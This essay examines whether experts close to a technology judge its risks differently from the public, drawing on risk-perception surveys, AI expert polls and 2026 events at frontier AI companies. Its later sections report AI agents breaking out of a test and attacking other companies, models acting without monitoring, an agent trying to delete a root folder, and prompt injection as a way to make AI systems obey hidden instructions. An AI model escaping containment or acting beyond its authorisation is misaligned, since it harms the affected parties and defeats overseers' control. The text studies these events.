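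In December 1984, American agencies crashed an airliner carrying a fuel designed to reduce fires. Television viewers saw the plane burn and concluded that the fuel had failed. Specialists knew that a steel pylon had entered one of the engines, making the crash more severe than planned, and that some passengers could have escaped. Viewers saw the crash up close but could not interpret what they saw, so the fuel looked worse to them than the test had shown.

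Experience with a product can mislead people too. American motorists and firms campaigned for a battery additive called AD-X2 after government scientists found it had no significant effect. The campaign was so strong that the director of the National Bureau of Standards briefly lost his job. The additive's supporters had used it but had not compared treated batteries with untreated ones.

It is hard to decide whose experience is relevant before anyone knows the answer. Collins and Evans admit they have little to say about which fields should count. The ministry might have called sheep behaviour irrelevant to a radiation problem until its own experiment went wrong. Jasanoff (2003), in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, objected that public participation also lets people challenge how experts have framed a question. Someone can usefully ask why a safety test leaves out the rails without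 being able to calculate what the rails would do.

### How to test the trough

A brand-new technology may have no trough, because its makers are its only users. If the curve is right, one will form as managers, investors and customers commit themselves to results they did not produce. Their doubts should fall faster than the makers'. An engineer who becomes a manager should also grow more confident in the same device, even if nobody has improved it.

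A researcher could test this by asking everyone the same question with a checkable answer, such as how likely a device is to fail an agreed safety test within a year. The table gives invented average answers for four possible results.

| Result | Makers | Committed users | People who work on a rival technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trough | 20% | 5% | 40% |
| Doubt rises with distance | 5% | 10% | 40% |
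| Doubt falls with distance | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Distance makes no difference | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Any row except the top one would count against MacKenzie, and the same result across several technologies would refute him. A survey that combined makers and managers could not test his claim this way. With equal numbers of each, their combined average would be 12.5% in the top row and 7.5% in the next, both far below the rivals' 40%. Surveys that only compare experts with the public have the same weakness.

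The researcher would also have to avoid making the theory true by definition. The right side of the curve is bound to be high if "opponents" means people who doubt the technology, and the middle is bound to be low if "committed users" excludes managers who have lost faith. It would be fairer to sort people by job before asking them anything, and to keep following those who resign.

Even a clear trough would not show who was right. If 5% of such devices failed the test, the managers in the top row would have given the best estimate, perhaps only because nobody had told them what could go wrong.

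## Do experts rate risks lower than the public, and why?

Surveys that compare experts with the public can help with some simpler questions on which the four views disagree, though they can't test the certainty trough. One is whether experts rate risks lower than the public does. If they do, the reason may be that they know more, or that their employer and their stake in the technology incline them to be reassuring. The views also disagree about whether working close to a technology helps people notice slow harm or keeps them from noticing it.

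People who trust engineers expect experts' risk estimates to match accident records more closely than the public's do. Critics of company engineers expect experts with the same training to give different answers depending on who pays them. Researchers can check both predictions, but they can learn less from surveys about harm that develops slowly, because they seldom know the right answer when they ask.

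### Thirty hazards and fifteen experts

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues in Oregon asked four groups to rate the risk of death from 30 activities and technologies: members of the League of Women Voters, college students, members of a service club, and 15 professional risk assessors. The table gives each group's rank for five of the hazards, with 1 as the riskiest.

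| Hazard | League of Women Voters | Students | Service club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |

The experts ranked X-rays higher than the lay groups did, and everyone put cars and smoking near the top, although the first row became famous as evidence that the public exaggerates risk. A ranking also can't show who is more worried overall, because someone who thinks every hazard is ten times as deadly as the experts think it is will produce the same list.

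The experts' ratings closely followed each hazard's annual deaths. The lay groups' ratings followed them only loosely, and wrong estimates of deaths don't fully explain why. When Slovic's team asked the League members and the students to estimate deaths in an average year, both groups gave nuclear power the lowest figure of all 30 hazards. They still rated it the riskiest because they also imagined a disastrous year. Lay ratings tended to rise when people dreaded a hazard, could not control it, or thought it might kill many people at once. The experts seem to have taken "risk" to mean expected deaths, so part of the disagreement was about values.

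The experts included a geographer, an economist, a lawyer and a government regulator. They knew a lot about risk in general, but few if any of them built the things they were rating. Most were independent outsiders by the definitions used for Waymo and its critics, so their low rating of nuclear power's risk provides little evidence about whether a reactor engineer's salary affects the engineer's judgement.

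### Nine studies and a test on underwriters

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed the nine empirical studies that had compared the two groups and found little evidence that experts and the public judge risk differently or that experts are more accurate, though many writers by then took both for granted. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts also differed from the public in social and demographic ways known to affect judgements of risk, so nobody could tell how much of a difference came from expertise.

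Rowe and Wright did not show that experts and the public judge risk the same way. The nine studies they reviewed, several of them poor, could easily have missed a real difference. The main effect of their review is that a defender of engineers can no longer cite "the research" as proof that experts are right and the public wrong.

According to *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002), only one earlier study had checked experts' and laypeople's estimates against true death rates. In that 1985 study by Slovic's group, 15 experts from mixed backgrounds came closer to the true figures than the laypeople did. Wright and his colleagues ran a stricter test that compared a larger group of experts, underwriters who estimate risks for insurers, with university students. They asked both groups how often various events kill people and how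 often each event is fatal to those it happens to.

The underwriters did better on several measures, but only slightly. Both groups overestimated the likelihood of death and underestimated how much more common some causes are than others. Suppose one disease kills 1,000 people a year and another kills 10. Someone who guesses 5,000 and 200 has overestimated both and shrunk the ratio between them from 100 to 25. That person still has the diseases in the right order, and both groups were quite good at ordering causes of death.

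Underwriters have no obvious reason to play down danger, because their employers lose money if they misjudge it. The test therefore comes fairly close to measuring knowledge alone, and the knowledge did not help much. But the test covered familiar threats to life, which students also hear about. Wright and colleagues did not test the kind of knowledge that a student can't get from the news, such as an engineer's knowledge that two pumps share one power supply.

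### Same training, different employer

To look for an affiliation effect, researchers compare experts who have the same training but different employers, which holds knowledge roughly constant.

In a survey that psychologists reported in 1992, laypeople and members of the Society of Toxicology differed widely on basic ideas about chemical risk. Laypeople were more inclined to think that anyone exposed to a cancer-causing chemical would probably get cancer, while toxicologists paid more attention to the dose. On this point the experts knew more. But the toxicologists also differed among themselves, and those in industry tended to see chemicals as more benign than those in universities or government. Toxicologists were sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on people, even though much of their field depends on such studies. An employer's influence may be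 strongest on questions like this, where experts can honestly interpret the data in more than one way.

Slovic and two colleagues later compared how senior managers at a multinational chemical company, British toxicologists and the Canadian public rated chemical risks. The managers tended to give the lowest ratings and the public the highest. As MacKenzie would predict, the managers were more confident than the people who study the evidence, although the toxicologists did not make the chemicals.

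For a 1993 article on nuclear waste, Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers and looked separately at how field and employer related to their views of risk. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists at universities or in state and local government saw greater risks than business consultants and employees of federal bodies or private laboratories. The federal government was looking for a place to bury the waste, so its scientists were closer to being insiders than their public employment might suggest.

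### How people come to be experts

An employer could change its scientists' beliefs, or it could attract people who already share its views. Identity-protective cognition could change beliefs, since staff want their colleagues' respect. Ordinary job-hunting is enough to bring in like-minded people, because someone who fears nuclear power is unlikely to apply to a reactor company.

University and industry experts can differ in how much they trust an industry even if no one's job has changed their beliefs. Suppose 200 graduates train together and half of them distrust the industry. If 60 of the distrustful graduates and 40 of the others take university jobs, and the rest go into the industry, 60% of the university staff will distrust the industry, compared with 40% of the industry staff. To find out whether jobs alter beliefs, researchers would have to question people before they start work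 and again years later, as Cech did with engineering students. The surveys of toxicologists and nuclear scientists did neither.

The difference between biologists and physicists could come from their training or from the kinds of people who choose each field. Davis's idea of microscopic vision suggests that training plays some part, since biologists learn to think about what radiation does to tissue, while engineers learn to think about how to contain it.

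Sex is another rival explanation. Men tend to rate technological risks lower than women do, though nobody has settled why. Since most engineers are men, the experts in a sample may rate risks lower partly because few of them are women. Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic reported in 1997 that women scientists saw greater risks in nuclear technology than men scientists did, so a scientific education does not remove the difference.

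### American AI experts and the public

Surveys about AI are large enough to test some of these explanations. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts between August and October 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It found the experts through lists of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, which covered ethics and policy as well as engineering. The public sample is nationally representative, but the expert results describe only those who replied.

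The experts were much more hopeful about AI in general, but the two groups were often close on specific dangers.

| Opinion | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
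| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

Where experts and the public differ most on the dangers of AI, the experts may be describing their own prospects. Someone who publishes research on AI will probably benefit from it, while someone who answers phones for a living may not. Each could be right about their own future without knowing more than the other. Experts were more pessimistic than the public about some jobs. For example, 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, perhaps because fewer people outside the field had followed the progress of driverless vehicles.

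The experts worried less than the public about loss of human connection, which would be a slow harm. Both groups were similarly worried about bias, another possible slow harm. Neither result shows which group is right.

Of all the answers in the survey, those about companies best separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of where an expert works. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 59% of the public and 39% of experts at private companies. If knowledge of AI made people trust AI companies, the university experts should have trusted them more than the public did, but they did not. The university experts were also no more suspicious of authority in general than the company experts, since both groups had similar confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI.

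This looks like an affiliation effect, but the percentages nearly match those in the example of the 200 graduates, so people's choice of job could explain all of it. Company staff may also know things about their colleagues' conduct that professors don't, and trust in companies is only partly a judgement about danger.

The larger share of men among the experts explains only about a sixth of the 39-point gap with the public. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure for experts was 56%, which implies that about three-quarters of those who answered were men. With equal numbers of men and women, that figure would fall to about 50%, and the gap would shrink to roughly 33 points. Women experts were also more hopeful than men in the general public, 22% of whom expected a positive effect. The rest of the gap must come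 from knowledge, self-selection or a stake in the technology.

Pew Research Center ran both surveys in 2024, before much of the recent progress in AI. In June 2025 it surveyed the public again, but not experts. In that survey, 50% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51% the year before.

### Seventy-one statements about AI

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 academic AI researchers, most of them in Germany, with 1,100 members of the German public. Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. They used six-point scales to rate how likely each outcome was, how much risk it carried for them personally, how useful it would be, and how good or bad it would be overall. The paper converts these ratings to a scale from −100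 to +100, so one step on the original scale equals 40 points.

One statement was that AI "independently drives automobiles". Both groups thought this likely, the public slightly more so (an average of 69, against 60 for the experts). But the experts rated the risk at −11 and the public at +36, or about 3.2 and 4.4 on the original scale, a difference of little more than one step. The experts also rated driverless cars as more useful (55 against 22) and better overall (50 against 4).

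The ratings do not show that the German public misjudged the danger, because the question has no checkable answer. The experts' average also probably rests on about 25 people, since each of the 119 experts rated only 15 of the 71 statements. A researcher might have been thinking of injury statistics, and a member of the public of a car driving past a school bus.

Across all the statements, the experts rated risk at 19 and the public at 35, but on some statements the experts rated it higher than the public did.

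| In ten years, AI … | Experts' risk rating | Public's risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| makes society lazy | 10 | 38 |
| leads to personal loneliness | 18 | 40 |
| destroys many jobs | 46 | 49 |
| divides society | 58 | 47 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 62 | 38 |
| independently writes news | 70 | 50 |

All of these could be slow harms, so if working closely with a technology generally made slow harms harder to see, the experts should have rated them all lower than the public did. They did so for loneliness and laziness, but they saw more risk than the public in social division and in AI that favours some groups over others. AI researchers have published a great deal on biased systems and automated text, and much less on loneliness, so they may have noticed the slow harms that their own field studies, which would fit microscopic vision quite well.

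The researchers also conclude that experts give less weight to risk than the public does when judging whether AI is good overall. They found this difference when they compared one person with another, but risk had almost the same weight in both groups when they compared one statement with another, so the conclusion depends on the method. The groups also largely agreed on which developments would be good and which bad, with a correlation of 0.86 (1 would be perfect agreement).

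Men made up 78% of the experts but only 48% of the public sample. The experts were also younger, with a median age of about 37 compared with 51. Brauner and colleagues did not adjust the overall comparison for either difference, the same flaw Rowe and Wright found in older research. Nearly all the experts were academics, so the survey can't show what engineers at AI companies think.

### Practitioners who are gloomier than expected

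Experts were much gloomier in a survey that recruited participants differently. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 76 people who research or develop AI and 212 members of the public, mainly in Europe, in 2025. They recruited through university email lists, industry contacts and social media posts. Among the practitioners, 46% said that AI's effect on society was already negative, compared with 83% of the public.

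The gap is as wide as Pew's, but both groups are unhappier. Some of this may come from differences between countries or from the later date. Some probably comes from recruitment, because people with strong feelings about AI are more likely to answer a post about it. A survey like this can roughly show the difference between two groups, but its percentages don't describe AI practitioners in general.

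About 30% of the public respondents worked in technology outside AI, and Loakman and Lin found no statistically significant difference between them and the other public respondents. General technical skill therefore does not seem to make people much more hopeful about AI. The difference between AI practitioners and the public appears to come from something specific to AI, perhaps knowledge of the systems, a career that depends on them, or the interest that led people into the field. But the technology group had only about 60 people, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference.

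31% of practitioners said companies should be allowed to train AI on public material without the copyright holder's explicit consent, compared with 4% of the public. Practitioners know better than most people how much text a model needs, but the question is mostly about what companies owe to writers and artists. Practitioners also stand to gain if such training is allowed.

### Familiarity with the arguments for concern

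Knowing how to build a technology is different from knowing the arguments about its dangers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find out whether those least worried about catastrophe had come across the reasons for worrying. About two-thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth were AI safety researchers.

Nearly all of them knew standard machine-learning methods, but 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. The term refers to the idea that an AI system with almost any goal will tend to pursue certain other goals along the way, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the idea at least fairly well. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives this figure as the share who had heard of it.

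People who knew the term better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. The link looks stronger for "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Of those who knew this term well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

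Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. The survey had about ten safety researchers, most of whom came through one fellowship on AI safety. Suppose all ten were among the roughly 26 people who knew "scalable oversight" well, and none of them agreed that people can always turn an AI off. Then about 25% of the other 16 agreed, and excluding the safety researchers would cut the difference in agreement from 26 points to 16.

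Field also tried to change participants' minds by randomly assigning each of them to read one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. If ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have had a larger effect, although a short passage is a weak substitute for years of reading. Only 87 people reached the last part, about 22 for each of the four texts, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

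Industry staff were the most inclined to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.6 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, compared with 3.3 for academics and 1.6 for safety researchers. But industry staff were also the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. These averages are rough because the response rate was about 10% and only about 18 respondents were from industry.

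"Industry" also covers very different jobs, from a data scientist at a bank to a researcher at one of the few companies that build the most advanced systems. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews about AI that automates AI research and might then improve itself at increasing speed. Every participant from a leading company took this possibility seriously and described regular discussions of it at work. The academics had often given it little thought, and one remarked that "skepticism is like a cultural thing in academia".

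On this question, the people closest to the work were the ones paying attention to a danger, which contradicts the simple claim that insiders ignore risks. They may have paid attention because they see what new systems can do before anyone else. They may also have joined because they found such ideas exciting, and people can talk about a scenario without thinking it dangerous. Some AI employees have gone further and signed open letters of warning.

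### Hope for benefits and fear of catastrophe

Experts who are "more positive about AI" may still see a substantial risk of catastrophe. When people are asked whether AI will be good for the country, they have to weigh its benefits against its harms. Someone who expects a 90% chance of great benefits and a 10% chance of disaster can honestly answer "positive", although 10% is ten times the working engineers' estimate of the chance of losing a space shuttle on a given flight.

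Many AI researchers are optimistic about superhuman AI but still see some chance of catastrophe. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed more than 2,700 people who had published at leading AI conferences. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Field reports that roughly 40% of all respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%.

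Rating scales can hide such differences. On a six-point scale from "will not happen" to "will happen", the German experts gave the statement that AI "destroys humanity" an average of 1.6, and the public gave it 3.0 (−76 and −20 after rescaling). The public clearly found it easier to imagine. But two experts might both tick the lowest box even if one thinks the chance is 5% and the other thinks it is 1 in 10,000, a 500-fold difference.

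The experts rated the risk of the end of humanity at 31, less than half the 70 they gave to AI that independently writes news. Since they can't have thought news stories would do more damage, they were probably combining the size of each harm with its probability. The public may have weighted the two differently.

When researchers ask directly for probabilities, experts can sound far more alarmed than Pew's respondents. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three anonymous rounds in late 2025 and let them revise their estimates after reading one another's reasons. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With affordable precautions, five risks still exceeded 10%, and three of those could do slow harm: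 damage to the environment, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

"Catastrophe" here could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030, partly because they used a much higher threshold, in one case 800 million deaths. The panelists were experts in the risks of AI, and many had presumably chosen that work because the risks worried them, so their estimates can't be taken as the views of AI engineers in general.

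## What AI developers said and did in 2025 and 2026

In 2026 many people who build AI warned the public about it under their own names, a few gave up or lost their jobs, and two leading companies delayed parts of their work. This conduct is better evidence than a survey of whether working closely with a technology makes people more or less aware of its dangers, because experts risk nothing by answering a survey.

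People can be close to AI in different ways. Researchers at frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models and see them before anyone else. Engineers at many other firms build products on those models. Executives decide what to train, sell or postpone, and users see only the finished product.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reprints the statement.

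The signatories argue that AI companies may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They say society might need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone at once. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they do not ask for a stop or a pause.

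Some signatories gave reasons based on opinions they had formed in their daily work, which an outsider would struggle to form at first hand. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind wrote that his field can test whether an AI system behaves well, but not whether it will continue to do so when it matters. An OpenAI employee said he used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, but now rather wished they were harder to find.

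### Who signed and who did not

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a page on the code-sharing site GitHub, copied the list on the day it appeared. It then had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous, and 47% came from Anthropic. That evening Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi quotes, compared a slightly later count with the number of employees shown on LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
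|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

About 96% of the employees in this table had not signed, but the percentages are rough because the LinkedIn counts include sales staff and recruiters as well as researchers. The signatories also include a recruiter, an account executive and someone who secures Google's cloud services for media companies. Nobody has published how many people who build frontier models read the statement and declined to sign it, which would be the most useful figure.

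Without that figure, a share of 10% could mean that half of a company's staff agreed with the statement and one in five of those signed, or that only an eighth agreed and four in five of those signed. The signatures are therefore a rough minimum for agreement. The request was also carefully mild, so people could sign without thinking that the danger was near or that anyone should slow down yet.

Closeness to the technology also does not easily explain the difference between the companies. Staff at all three work on frontier models, yet Anthropic's were about five times as likely to sign as Google's. Anthropic may attract people who already worry about AI. Its chief executive also signed, so an employee who cared about colleagues' respect had little reason not to sign.

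Many of the best-known signatories work on safety. Like Exxon's climate scientists, they are paid to look for dangers, and they have found one. This is evidence that a company's own specialists can see a danger clearly, but it is weaker evidence that building AI makes people notice the danger, because someone who trains models all day may have no reason to look for it.

The number of people who gave their names is still a change from 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter about risk, six of them anonymously. The Hill quotes their complaint that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies. About a quarter of the 2026 group was anonymous, down from almost half in 2024. But the 2026 group was making a request of the government with its employers' approval, whereas the earlier group was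 criticising its employers.

### Coxon's resignation and the Palisade testimonies

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, signed the July statement. Six weeks later he resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. In a New York Times report that The Irish Times reprinted, he said his feelings had built up gradually and "eventually kind of snapped". A colleague at Anthropic wrote in a staff chat, "It's what we've all been saying", which suggests that some staff were more worried in private than they had been in public.

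Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff offered to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, collected video testimonies from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the staff said that their fears were sincere and that the companies celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. Rosie Campbell said OpenAI had become more divided into separate units and harder for staff to steer before she left in 2024. Palisade sought out worried people, so its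 videos cannot show how common such views are.

Fears inside AI companies also rose after July, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision. The New York Times reported that employees of three companies were meeting to discuss whether they could control what they were building. But the public grew more alarmed in the same months for the same reason. To show that working on AI affected insiders' views, a researcher would need to know whether those views changed earlier or more than outsiders' did.

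### The charge of marketing

Critics have long suspected that AI companies' warnings are a form of advertising, because calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. The July statement gives this suspicion some support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, which required nothing of them immediately.

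Marketing explains the private messages less well, since staff did not write them for customers, and it does not explain why a researcher would resign. Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to tell investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That is weak evidence either way, because companies list dangers in investor documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

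The stronger objection is that most signatories went on building the technology. They reply that nobody gains if one company stops. Suppose two companies each score 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race, while a company that races alone scores 4 and leaves the other with 1. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. The companies also cannot easily agree to slow down, because they fear breaking competition law. It therefore makes sense for people who believe this to ask the government to act.

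Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much this is a coordination problem. He thinks someone who is doing a very dangerous thing should simply slow down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building AI more capable than people, made a similar criticism of the July wording. He wrote that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would destroy civilisation, the authorities would close it at once, and he thought the bridge's engineers would look bad if they began by praising the commute.

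Professional self-image can also keep people at work. Coxon said that Anthropic believed it was the only responsible company and was therefore racing to get there first (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*). If every company believes this about itself, sincere belief in the danger makes each one go faster.

### Pauses in training

The companies sometimes slowed down on their own. Fortune (2026) reported that by early September OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, though both were also said to be working on more powerful models. Later that month OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after further breaches, and said it had also held back the release of a more powerful one.

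On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* he called the delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

OpenAI's September pause is the kind of learning from failure that Petroski described. Anthropic, by contrast, said that no security incident lay behind its delay, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. That makes Anthropic's decision better evidence of foresight. The decision came two weeks after the company's record stock-market debut. Its shares had fallen the week before, but they rose by more than 10% that day. Investors may have been reacting to something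 else, but there is no sign that the delay reduced their support for Anthropic.

A six-week delay also seems far too small a response to a 10% risk of extinction. Amodei asked for stronger measures, including a government power to halt dangerous projects and a 60- to 90-day wait before companies use their newest models to train the next ones. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay calling for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but they proposed no way to enforce those limits.

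If MacKenzie's certainty trough applies, executives should be more confident than researchers. Their public statements were often similar, but they seem to have disagreed more in private. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that researchers and executives disagreed about whether to continue developing the most advanced models. Several workers doubted that management took safety seriously. This is consistent with the trough but doesn't confirm it, because people who talk to reporters about such disputes are likely to be the unhappy ones.

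### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had signed the July statement. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, the independent organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Balesni says in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups. He denies leaking its intellectual property.

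OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had disclosed. Its statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, denies that the firings had anything to do with raising concerns. The company did not say what the breach was (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

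The two sides disagreed much less about the danger. Korbak had warned for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think, which he considered one of the best ways to catch them misbehaving. OpenAI agreed that preserving this ability would take a commitment from the whole industry. In this case, closeness to the technology did reveal a problem, since few people outside a frontier company could have noticed such a loss as it happened.

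The public can use what insiders know only if insiders are allowed to share it. Engineering codes include both a duty of confidentiality and a duty to the public, and a researcher who works with an outside investigator has to satisfy both. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong may decide to say less to outsiders. Silence from OpenAI's staff would then be poor evidence that they saw nothing to worry about.

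### Trust that grows because nothing went wrong

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued in an essay that AI companies were repeating the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the essay at length in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* and says it addresses a worry he has long had.

Their main example is prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email. The system may obey these instructions as if its user had given them. Rehberger argues that companies let a language model's output trigger important actions even though the model does not follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker is involved. Because this usually goes well, the companies become less careful or remove the human check, and then mistake the lack of a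 successful attack for proof of good security.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose an agent does something harmful in one task out of 1,000, and 10,000 people each use it for 500 tasks. About 6,100 of them will never see it do any harm, and may conclude that they no longer need to check it. Across all users, though, there will have been about 5,000 harmful actions. The company that runs the service could notice this if it collected reports, but a typical user could not. Experience is even less useful against attackers, who can wait until a target is worth the trouble.

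Vaughan's term, "normalization of deviance", fits only some of this behavior. Many AI products never had a standard that could be lowered, as NASA's O-rings did, so a company that trusts such a product too much may simply be careless. The term fits better where a firm once required a person to approve each action and later dropped the requirement because nothing had gone wrong.

Willison wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused serious economic harm. The Hugging Face attack seven months later was an alarming incident of a different kind, and reports about it described working habits inside the AI companies. OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test, and Anthropic's models broke into three companies while running without the monitoring that Anthropic uses on public versions. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan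 of the think tank GovAI says that models inside AI companies often have not gone through much safety testing, and that published tests may not resemble the way staff use the models.

Testers may have good reason to switch off a safeguard, since they want to learn what a model can do without it. Doing so deliberately is not in itself normalisation, but it becomes normalisation if staff at first treat the unprotected model as hazardous and then handle it more casually each time nothing happens. The investigations established what was switched off, but that is not enough to show whether normalisation occurred.

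A former spacecraft test engineer had compared AI developers with NASA two years earlier in *Reflections on safety*, an essay on the OECD's AI site. The engineer gave SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarine hulls watertight, as an example of a better organisation. The navy has not lost a certified submarine since the programme began in 1963, though it lost the *Scorpion* in 1968 after schedule pressure had left that submarine uncertified.

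### What IBM's developers put first

Most engineers who work with AI do not train frontier models. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM, all building agents for customers or staff. Each developer chose the principles that most concerned them from a list that included privacy, fairness and social wellbeing. They then ranked five risks they had rated relevant to their product, and described how their team had tried to control one of them.

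The developers knew their products' faults well, and working closely with the products clearly helped them see some dangers. Nineteen, more than half, worried that the agent would be inaccurate, often because small errors add up over a long task. Sixteen worried that nobody could trace or explain its actions. One developer's agent had alarmed the security team by "trying to find and delete root folder". Seventeen said their safety checks were unreliable, often because the checks also used AI.

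The developers gave priority to risks that threatened the product's performance, its users' trust or the company's legal position. Lee and colleagues contrast this with a survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries, who named jobs and privacy among their main concerns about AI. The developers did not treat job loss as a central concern. The contrast is weaker on privacy, because 14 of them worried about agents leaking confidential or personal information. They saw a leak as a product failure, and thought less about how much personal data an agent would collect even when it worked perfectly.

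Dividing up the work made some harms easier to overlook. Fifteen developers described risks that belonged to another team or lay outside their job. One said, "I'm the tech guy", and called regulatory questions "not really my concern". Another had put off dealing with the risk that an agent would exploit its users' trust, because that came much later in the product plan. A third thought the office worker using the tool was to blame if it worked badly. Safety measures also had visible drawbacks. Twenty-two developers said the measures added engineering work, and 12 said they made the agent perform worse.

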